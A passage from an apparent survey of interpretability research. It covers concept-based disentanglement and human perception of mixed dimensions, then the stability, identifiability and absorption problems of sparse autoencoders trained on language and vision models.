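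They also compared heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that matter most for a concept, with those of a reference network. They measured overlap as the area that both maps cover divided by the area that at least one covers. For simple concepts, the overlap was 0.74 for CoLiDR's two most important dimensions and 0.31 for concept bottleneck models. They chose an automatic comparison because people looking at heatmaps tend to see what they expect. But a heatmap over hair fits "black hair" and "wavy hair" equally well, so the overlap shows that the model used the right part of the image, not that a person would understand the dimension.

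CoLiDR learns its dimensions without factor labels and assumes that the VAE makes them independent. By Theorem 1, independent dimensions can still be completely entangled. The dimensions that contribute to "brown hair" may therefore themselves be mixtures that nobody can name.

A method can also recover concepts without recovering all the factors. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines a simple concept as a direction a in the space of latent variables z. Images share the value b of that concept when a · z = b. "Small dark red objects" combines two such concepts, redness and size. The data consist of a general set of images and further sets made by filtering, for instance by keeping mostly dark red objects. Under mild assumptions, n simple concepts require n + 2 differently selected data sets, however many latent variables there are. The concepts'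 values are then identifiable up to order, scale and a shift.

This makes task-specific concepts more practical, since a user who cares about three concepts needs five data sets rather than hundreds. But h + v is a direction just as h is, and the theorem applies equally to both. Whoever filters the images decides which directions count as concepts, and the proof holds whether or not that person chooses well.

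### Blocks of factors that belong together

Marconato and colleagues propose conditions under which mixed concepts remain interpretable. Block-wise alignment divides the human concepts and the model's dimensions each into non-overlapping groups, and each group of dimensions depends on only one group of concepts. Concepts within a group may mix if the mixing is invertible once any noise is averaged out, and if a person can understand it well enough to predict its effects. A name such as "position" then applies to the whole group rather than to any single dimension.

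Two codes for the position of a heart illustrate what it takes to follow how factors are mixed. The table shows how each code changes when the heart moves one unit to the right.

| Move | Change in (h + v, h − v) | Change in (h² − v², 2hv) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) to (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| (1, 2) to (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |

Both codes are invertible as long as h and v are positive. In the first, a step to the right always has the same effect, so a person can learn the rule from a few examples, but in the second the effect depends on where the heart is. The second code is a conformal map, which Marconato and colleagues mention as a kind of mixing that may be too hard to follow. They accept rotations, shifts and rescaling of the coordinates.

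Whether a mixed code is easy to read also depends on what its factors mean. Suppose that h is the length of a nose and v is how blue the sky is. The code (h + v, h − v) is as simple as before, but anyone who lengthens the nose also changes a number they may have taken for the colour of the sky. A diagonal change in position is still a movement, but people have no word for a combination of nose length and sky colour. Marconato and colleagues say that concepts in one group must be "semantically compatible", and they regard this as a question for psychology.

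Even for position, people can read the mixture only if they consider both numbers together. In the study by Ross and colleagues, the student who found the diagonal sliders confusing was trying to name them one at a time. The printer technician has the same problem with the two motor positions.

"Heart on the left" does not fit the definition of block-wise alignment. It isn't invertible, since the answer "no" could mean a square, an ellipse or a heart on the right. Using it together with "heart in the top half" would also require overlapping groups, because both concepts involve shape, and Marconato and colleagues mention such groups only as a possible extension. Their ordinary definition of concept alignment could cover the example if "heart on the left" were already one of the person's concepts, but it doesn't explain why some combinations become concepts and others don't.

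### Mixtures that people perceive as one

Since the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists have studied which properties of an object people can attend to separately. Algom and Fitousi, in *Half a century of research on garner interference and the separability-integrality distinction*, credit Wendell Garner with the generally accepted distinction between integral and separable dimensions. Brightness and saturation are integral. Smith and Kemler (1977) report in *Developmental Trends in Free Classification* that students sorting colours quickly by brightness are slowed down if saturation varies too. Garner wrote that when dimensions are integral, "they are not perceived as dimensions at all". Size and shape are separable, so people can judge one and ignore the other.

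Judgements of similarity give another test. Bimler, Izmailov and Paramei (2013), in *Processing bimodal stimuli*, describe the usual formula for how different two objects look when they differ by a on one dimension and by b on another:

D = (|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The value of p is about 1 for separable dimensions, so the two differences add up, and about 2 for integral dimensions, which gives the ordinary straight-line distance. The table shows the effect of describing the same two objects on axes turned by 45 degrees.

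| Differences | D with p = 1 | D with p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 on the original axes | 7 | 5 |
| 4.95 and 0.71 on the rotated axes | 5.66 | 5 |

With p = 2, the rotation makes no difference, for the same reason that rotating a round cloud of Gaussian sources doesn't change its distribution. If people perceive two factors in this way, their similarity judgements fit the original factors and a rotated mixture equally well. With p = 1, the axes matter, and a rotated code no longer matches what people perceive.

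Learning experiments suggest something similar. *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* (Blunden, Wang et al., 2015) describes a study that used pictures of cars blended from other cars. The pictures varied along two integral dimensions. People learned to sort them by a diagonal rule, which depends on both dimensions, as well as by a rule that depends on only one.

Width and height are a more familiar case. People tend to see them together as area or overall shape (Talkad Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov, 2026, *Studying the Separability of Visual Channel Pairs in Symbol Maps*). If a program draws rectangles by width and height, a model with a single dimension for area would mix those two factors, but people would probably find that dimension easy to read. As with "heart on the left", the value doesn't determine the factors, since an area of 12 could mean 3 by 4 or 2 by 6.

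The distinction between integral and separable dimensions helps explain why mixtures such as area are easy to read, but it fits the examples from Sinha and colleagues less well. Shape and position are probably separable, as colour and position are. People understand "heart on the left" because they can pick out each part and combine them, whereas they see area without first working out the width and height. Mixing integral dimensions doesn't guarantee a meaningful concept, since people may see that two colours differ without being able to say how. Blunden and colleagues also point out that people tend to think of colours in terms of brightness and saturation, so these dimensions keep some special status.

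There is also a serious objection to the idea of integral dimensions, which Blunden and colleagues attribute to Cheng and Pachella. Two dimensions may seem inseparable only because the experimenter chose different axes from the ones people use. People would then still have concepts they can separate, but different ones from the experimenter's. Marconato and colleagues draw the same distinction between generative factors and human concepts.

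### How much the answer varies

A designer could not rely on a fixed list of pairs to decide which factors to combine. According to *REFRESH*, which presents a model of similarity judgements, hue and colour intensity are integral with each other, but each is separable from shape. Many researchers see a continuum from integral to separable, with most pairs in between. Bimler and colleagues had five people rate coloured bars at different angles and found an average p of 1.3, but individual values ranged from 0.7 to 3.1.

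Age also affects how people group shapes. Smith and Kemler showed children three shapes at a time and asked which two went together. In a typical set, two shapes had the same size but very different brightness, while the third was close to one of them in both size and brightness. On two versions of the task, children of about 5 chose the pair that matched exactly on one property in 40% and 34% of their systematic answers, and children of about 11 did so in 66% and 68%. The younger children apparently relied more on overall similarity. Each age group had only ten children, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

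Training may even create new dimensions, so an expert may be able to read a code that a beginner can't. Blunden and colleagues describe an experiment by Goldstone and Steyvers in which people learned to sort blended faces by one arbitrary dimension. Afterwards they did better with a new rule at right angles to the old one than with a rule turned by 45 degrees, as if they had learned to see the faces along those axes. Some later experiments with other materials did not find this effect. Blunden and colleagues tested 16 people on similar faces and found that some pooled the two dimensions while others processed them separately.

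Talkad Sukumar and colleagues tested pairs of properties in a more practical setting. Participants saw a map with a symbol on each of 11 US states and had to click on the state whose symbol had a high value of one property while another varied. They were fastest and most accurate with colour and shape, and did worst with size and orientation. Results also depended on which of the two properties they had to read, and a single scale from integral to separable doesn't capture that difference.

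Size and orientation are both factors in dSprites. Even if a model separated them perfectly, a person might find it hard to judge them separately in the images. The map experiment showed orientation with thin lines, though, so the difficulty may differ for the hearts in dSprites.

### When a name hides a factor

Mixing factors is a problem when the name of a dimension leaves out a factor that changes the dimension's value. The name "heart on the left" includes both shape and position, but "horizontal position" as a name for h + v leaves out v, and "size" leaves out position if position also affects the dimension.

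A concept that is readable in principle can acquire a hidden factor during training. For one of the 3D Shapes questions, Sinha and colleagues found that the learned concept depended on the intended factors of floor hue, object hue and shape, but also on orientation, which was irrelevant. Someone who knew only the intended meaning would not expect the concept to change with the viewing angle. In a dSprites example, the irrelevant factor was colour, although every shape in dSprites is white. A true colour dimension would be constant and could not affect the answer, so either the link had no effect or the dimension encoded some other factor. In both cases, anyone who took the matrix as an explanation would be misled.

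"Attractiveness" is a harder case because its name mentions no factors. Everyone knows the word, but a model trained on several people's labels might rely on hair colour or make-up without the user noticing. This is a good argument for breaking such a concept into factors, as CoLiDR tries to do, provided that people can read those factors.

A concept can also mislead outside the task it was made for. "Heart on the left" works well for its original task, but someone who reused it to count hearts would miss all those on the right.

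### A direct test

The claim is about people, so a test would have to compare how well they use different codes for the same images. One group could receive the true factors, another a mixture designed to be readable, and a third an arbitrary mixture. Participants would predict how each number changes when the image changes, and which image matches a given change in the numbers. Their accuracy and speed would show whether the readable mixture helped, and the names they gave the dimensions would show whether they agreed on the meaning. Some trials should change a factor that a dimension's name doesn't mention, to check whether the dimension also depends on it. Because Sinha and colleagues claim that useful concepts depend on the task, the test should also include questions that each code was not designed for.

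The slider experiment by Ross and colleagues comes closest to a test of mixed concepts. According to *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024), it recorded completed puzzles, difficulty ratings, how long people took, how far they moved the sliders and how large their errors were. Ross and colleagues showed all the sliders together because research on learning suggests that interacting parts are harder to understand when people see them one at a time. Showing them together would also suit a test of mixed concepts. Ross and colleagues warn that people can do well at a practical task without understanding the model, so accuracy on the final question would not be enough to show understanding.

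The study's puzzles would not be a fair test of task-specific concepts, however, because participants had to rebuild a whole image. Someone with only two switches, for "heart on the left" and "heart in the top half", couldn't set the heart's size or angle. The study's closest example of a mixed concept was the control for choosing a handwritten digit, which most of the students liked. But the digits have no known factors, so this result can't show whether people would have found separate factors harder.

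Marconato and colleagues suggest user studies to find out which mixtures people can understand, but they did not run any. Nobody appears to have tested whether people understand task-specific mixtures better or worse than the true factors.

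## 2025 and 2026: the same problem in features extracted from large models

Researchers who look for readable features inside large models often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of a VAE. An SAE learns from the internal activity of an already trained network. For the small language model Pythia-160M, this activity is a list of 768 numbers per layer for each token (a word or part of a word). The SAE represents the list as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. As with VAEs, another training run might not find the same entries, and the entries might not match anything a person would name.

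### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the network's activity, a list of N numbers. The SAE computes

z = σ(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b.

Training adjusts W, D and b to bring x̂ close to x. The K columns of D are the dictionary entries, and K is usually much larger than N. The function σ sets most of the numbers in z to zero. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Older SAEs use ReLU as σ and penalize large values of z.

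Suppose x has two numbers and the dictionary has three entries, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Let k = 1 and b = 0, and let the encoder score each entry by its dot product with x. For x = (1.2, 1.6), the scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The SAE keeps only the largest and returns 2C, which equals x. For x = (3, 0), the scores are 3, 0 and 1.8, so it returns 3A.

Researchers read the entries as concepts because of a hypothesis about how networks store information, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) summarises. Under this hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction, and fits in more concepts than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated things. If only a few concepts are present at a time, an SAE should be able to separate them. To name an entry, researchers look at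 the texts that activate it, or ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common.

This setting differs from a VAE trained on dSprites in two ways. The dSprites images were generated from five known factors, whereas a large model's activity comes with no list of true factor values to check against. The main assumption is also sparsity instead of independence. Sparsity helps rule out the rotations behind the 2019 theorem, because rotating a sparse code can make it less sparse. For example, rotating the code (2, 0) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), which has two active entries instead of one.

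But a dictionary with more entries than dimensions adds another ambiguity, because different codes can give the same output. If the SAE in the example may use two entries, it can write (1.2, 1.6) as 2C or as 1.2A + 1.6B. The spark condition rules this out by requiring that no two codes with at most k active entries give the same output. It holds when any 2k entries are linearly independent. The dictionary in the example meets the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

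*Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses this condition to explain why SAEs can work. It proves that, under the condition and some further assumptions, a network trained to classify its inputs keeps enough information to determine all the sparse variables behind them. The theorem shows that a unique sparse solution exists, but an SAE's simple encoder may fail to find it.

### Whether two runs find the same features

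Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 entries and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed differed. An algorithm then paired the entries of the two SAEs to make the average similarity as high as possible, once for the rows of W and once for the columns of D. Paulo and Belrose counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

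By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their entries. SAEs with about 131,000 entries on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more SAEs on Pythia reduced the number of unique entries only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the entries in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Shared entries were easier to explain on average, but some unshared entries were clear too. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer, often non-English words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the legal feature.

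Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, were more optimistic. They measured agreement by the average

(1/K) Σᵢ |aᵢ · a′ᵢ| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖a′ᵢ‖),

where aᵢ is a dictionary entry from one run and a′ᵢ its partner from another. TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries, also trained on Pythia-160M, scored about 0.80.

The two results are closer than they look because the studies measured agreement differently. If 60% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of the entries would miss the threshold of 0.7. The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because 83% of the pairs that Song and colleagues examined had a similarity above 0.58. Song and colleagues also used SAEs half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, who had found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow, and selected the training settings that gave the most agreement.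 Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the reverse.

Agreement also depends on how often a feature is active. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained, entries active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, while the 33 most active entries reached 0.96. This is a problem for anyone looking for rare but important behaviour.

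### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Song and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on artificial data, for which they knew the true dictionary.

| Entries in the SAE | True features | Agreement with the truth | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the SAE has twice as many entries as it needs. The 80 spare entries differ from run to run, but they don't affect the score for agreement with the truth, which uses only the best match for each of the 80 true features. Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't always mean that an SAE has missed the true features.

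A theorem supports the high scores when the sizes match. If two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and both exactly reproduce a suitable set of samples using sparse codes, their entries are the same except for order and scale. The proof uses k · C(K, k)² samples, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from a dictionary of K. For 16,384 entries and k = 2, that is about 36 quadrillion samples. Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer samples may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

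For a real network, researchers can measure only agreement between runs, which corresponds to what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) apply this notion to SAEs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and almost the same codes, up to order and sign. They regard this as a bare minimum, because two different accounts of a network's mechanism can't both be right. The case with spare dictionary entries is a partial exception to this reasoning, since both runs found nearly all the true features.

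### A stable dictionary can give unstable codes

The definition mentions codes separately because a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary for which, given any encoder, another encoder reconstructs every input equally well but uses different dictionary entries for some inputs.

The simplest case adds a fourth entry, E = (0.8, 0.6), to the dictionary in the earlier example and sets k = 2. Then

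(1.4, 1.4) = 1.4A + 1.4B = C + E.

One run could describe this activity with A and B, and another with C and E, even if their dictionaries matched perfectly. An analyst would then name two different pairs of concepts for the same input. Nelson and colleagues note that this difficulty is well known in sparse coding. Their theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, and the dictionary in the proof is extreme because all its entries lie in a k-dimensional space.

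C and E cause trouble because they are nearly parallel. The classical remedy is the restricted isometry property, which requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sparse code z, with a small δ. In words, the output must be about as long as the code. For C − E, the squared length of the code is 2, but the output is (−0.2, 0.2), with a squared length of only 0.08. The inequality then requires δ to be at least 0.96. For A and B, δ can be 0.

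Nobody can check this for a realistic dictionary, because 4,096 entries with k = 40 give more than 10⁹⁶ combinations. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the inequality only for combinations formed by pooling the active entries of two inputs drawn at random from the data. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. They prove in their second theorem that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if both satisfy this property, both reconstruct the data well, and their entries occur in sufficiently varied combinations and amounts. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

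While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied amounts was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. The guarantee holds only for the distribution of the training data, and it doesn't imply that the shared dictionary is the true one.

### Three changes and their effects

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE:

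1. They kept the k numbers with the largest absolute values, so that an entry can have a negative weight. An ordinary TopK SAE often needs two opposite entries for this.
2. They added a penalty on active entries that are far from orthogonal, which approximates the new condition.
3. They replaced the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times.

The table shows results for artificial data and for Pythia-160M, with 4,096 entries and k = 40. "Dictionary" is the average cosine similarity after matching. "Codes" is the number of entries active in both runs, divided by the number active in at least one.

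| Model | Artificial: dictionary | Artificial: codes | Pythia: dictionary | Pythia: codes | Pythia: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| With change 1 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With changes 1 and 2 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With all three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

On the artificial data, the complete model is almost perfectly stable. On Pythia, most of the gain comes from allowing negative weights. An overlap of 0.40 means two runs agree on about 23 of the 40 active entries, and 0.63 means about 31. The penalty lowered the overlap on Pythia but raised it from 0.52 to 0.59 on DINOv2, an image model. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction on both models and the lowest overlap, but its code values on Pythia still differed less between runs than TopK's. No version beat TopK in both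 reconstruction and overlap on a real network. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training process is now the main obstacle.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder altogether. For each input, their method searches for the non-negative code a that minimises

½‖x − Da − b‖² + λ‖a‖₁,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the entries of a and λ sets how strongly the method favours sparse codes. It then recalculates the selected weights without the penalty, updates the dictionary, and repeats. Across two vision and two language models, the average similarity of dictionaries between runs was 0.84, and the average correlation of codes was 0.78. The improvement over the best SAE on each measure was 1.9% for dictionaries and 13.3% for codes. The search makes training slower, and Choi and colleagues tested only fairly small models.

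Their artificial data also give the best evidence for using stability as a proxy for correctness. Across methods and settings, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary and at 0.99 with recovery of the true codes. Choi and colleagues warn that agreement alone doesn't establish recovery. All of these tests used data that really were sparse sums of dictionary entries.

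### What theory can guarantee or predict

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) shows how to state such assumptions openly. It treats every extraction method as a guess about a generative model, which consists of a distribution over concepts and a rule that turns concepts into network activity. In one example, the activity takes two values, u and v, equally often. In the first model, concept c always produces u, concept d always produces v, and the two concepts are equally common. In the second, concept a occurs three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of cases and v in the rest, while concept b occurs the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both models predict the same activity, but when an analyst observes v, the concept must be d under the first model and is equally likely to be a or b under the second.

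The main theorem tests whether concepts are identifiable by comparing two sets of transformations. The first set contains those that turn one permitted concept distribution into another, and the second contains those that the permitted rules can compensate for. The concepts are identifiable if the only transformations in both sets are harmless ones, such as relabelling. In linear ICA with Gaussian sources, rotations belong to both sets, so the sources can't be identified. The theorem requires all permitted models to add noise in the same way. It covers known results on ICA and dictionary learning, but someone still has to choose which models to permit.

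Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the assumption that a model's activity is exactly a sparse sum of fixed directions, which they call atoms. If the inputs are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that also describes the activity exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once. Peng and colleagues also prove that an SAE that is too small to hold every atom still recovers the most common ones, given the right sparsity. This leads to predictions that they could test on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B:

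- **Entries should persist as SAEs grow.** About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 entries.
- **SAEs trained on different texts should share entries.** They shared 26% to 59%, whereas the directions found by PCA had a median overlap of 1%.

These results count against the view that an SAE's features are mostly accidents of training. They don't prove that atoms exist, since other explanations could also predict some overlap. The guarantee is also weak. If atom frequencies fall off as a power law with exponent 1.5, the number the theorem guarantees grows only with the cube root of the dictionary size. Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested the predictions on the internal layers of a language model.

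### When the right unit is unclear

Even if SAEs were stable at every size, a researcher would still have to choose the size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six entries, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE might have nine entries, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with just one. Sparsity favours the larger SAE, although each of its entries mixes two factors. The mixture "blue square" is as readable as "heart on the left", so a researcher can't use readability to choose between the two SAEs.

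Leask and colleagues found similar mixtures in real SAEs by training a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. An entry for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They also moved entries from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some entries added information that the smaller SAE lacked, while others only represented the same information differently. They conclude that the choice of SAE size is subjective and should depend on the task.

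In feature splitting, a broad entry in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Chanin and colleagues found separate entries for tokens that start with uppercase and lowercase L, a split they consider harmless. Absorption is more misleading. In an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found an entry that seemed to mean "starts with S" but was not active on the word "short". Another entry, for "short", also carried the information about the first letter. When they removed that information from the "short" entry, it no longer significantly affected the model's spelling.

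A test with artificial features shows why this happens. One feature occurred in 25% of the inputs, and a second occurred in 5%, always together with the first. A code with one entry per feature uses an average of 0.30 active entries per input. If the second entry represents both features when they occur together, and the first entry stays off, the average falls to 0.25 and the reconstruction is just as good. The SAE learned the second code. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and concluded that changing the size or sparsity was not enough to prevent it.

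Peng and colleagues predict that a large enough SAE will recover the broad feature again. An SAE with room for only one entry might learn "pet". With two entries, it does best by learning "pet and dog" and "pet and cat". With three, it can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. They found this pattern for words starting with "a". The table shows how often the entry for "a" was active on words with four different beginnings.

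| Entries in the SAE | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active entries as the largest ones, so overly strict sparsity may cause much of the splitting. It is still unknown whether this also holds for SAEs like those Chanin and colleagues tested. Even in theory, the directions remain partly undetermined when one feature always accompanies another. For example, the direction for "dog" can include a negative amount of "pet" if the "pet" entry rises to compensate, and both entries stay active on the same inputs as before.

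More stable methods don't necessarily find more familiar units. On the image model CLIP, Choi and colleagues' method found a "Golden Retriever" entry with a small dictionary. With a dictionary four times as large, six entries corresponded to it, for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. Ordinary SAEs kept the broad entry. A dog owner might prefer the broad entry, while someone studying how the model recognises dogs might prefer the six narrower ones.

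### What people preferred

Few studies have asked people about sparse features. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies on models that connect images with text. Its method, CEDAR, rotates the model's existing dimensions instead of training an SAE. After the rotation, a few dimensions hold most of the information about each image. CEDAR then names each dimension after the word in a fixed vocabulary whose representation is closest to it.

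In the first study, 23 people saw eight images, each with two lists of five concepts. One list came from CEDAR and the other from a Matryoshka SAE, a recent type of SAE that learns features at several levels of detail. Participants rated their preference on a five-point scale and tended to prefer CEDAR's lists. In the second study, 22 people saw eight images with six concepts each, three from each method. They selected all the concepts they considered relevant, and chose more of CEDAR's than the Matryoshka SAE's.

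In the third study, 21 people judged whether three captions for each of ten images described the image, partly described it or did not describe it. A text generator wrote the captions from the full representation, from CEDAR's sparse version, or from a sparse version made without the rotation. The captions from CEDAR did about as well as those from the full representation, while those made without the rotation did much worse. The rotation therefore helped preserve the image's content when few dimensions were active.

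These studies tested whether words suit pictures, which depends on the naming step as well as on the dimensions. Participants didn't have to predict when a dimension would be active or what changing it would do, unlike those who used the sliders in the study by Ross and colleagues. A name can also seem relevant but be inaccurate. For example, Kubaty and colleagues show a dimension that CEDAR named "lure", but "fishing" would be a better name because the images that activate it most include caught fish and anglers with their equipment. The comparison also didn't test stability, because participants didn't see results from different training runs.

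### What stability shows

A name given to a stable entry in one run can usually be reused in another. Song and colleagues had a language model explain matched entries from two runs and rate how similar the explanations were, from 1 to 10. Explanations of the most similar entries averaged 8.28, and those of the least similar averaged 1.71. But the ratings measure only how well the two explanations agree, so both could be wrong in the same way.

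More stable SAEs were also little better at finding concepts that people had specified in advance. Nelson and colleagues tested how well a few entries of an SAE's code could predict such concepts on Pythia. All four versions scored between 90.6% and 90.9%, although the overlap of their codes ranged from 0.38 to 0.63.

Absorption could even produce features that are stable but misleading, because it comes from the preference for sparse codes, which is the same in every run. Suppose that every SAE trained on a model had an entry for words that start with S, except "short". The runs would agree perfectly, and researchers would probably name the entry "starts with S" each time, even though people have no concept that covers every word starting with S except "short".
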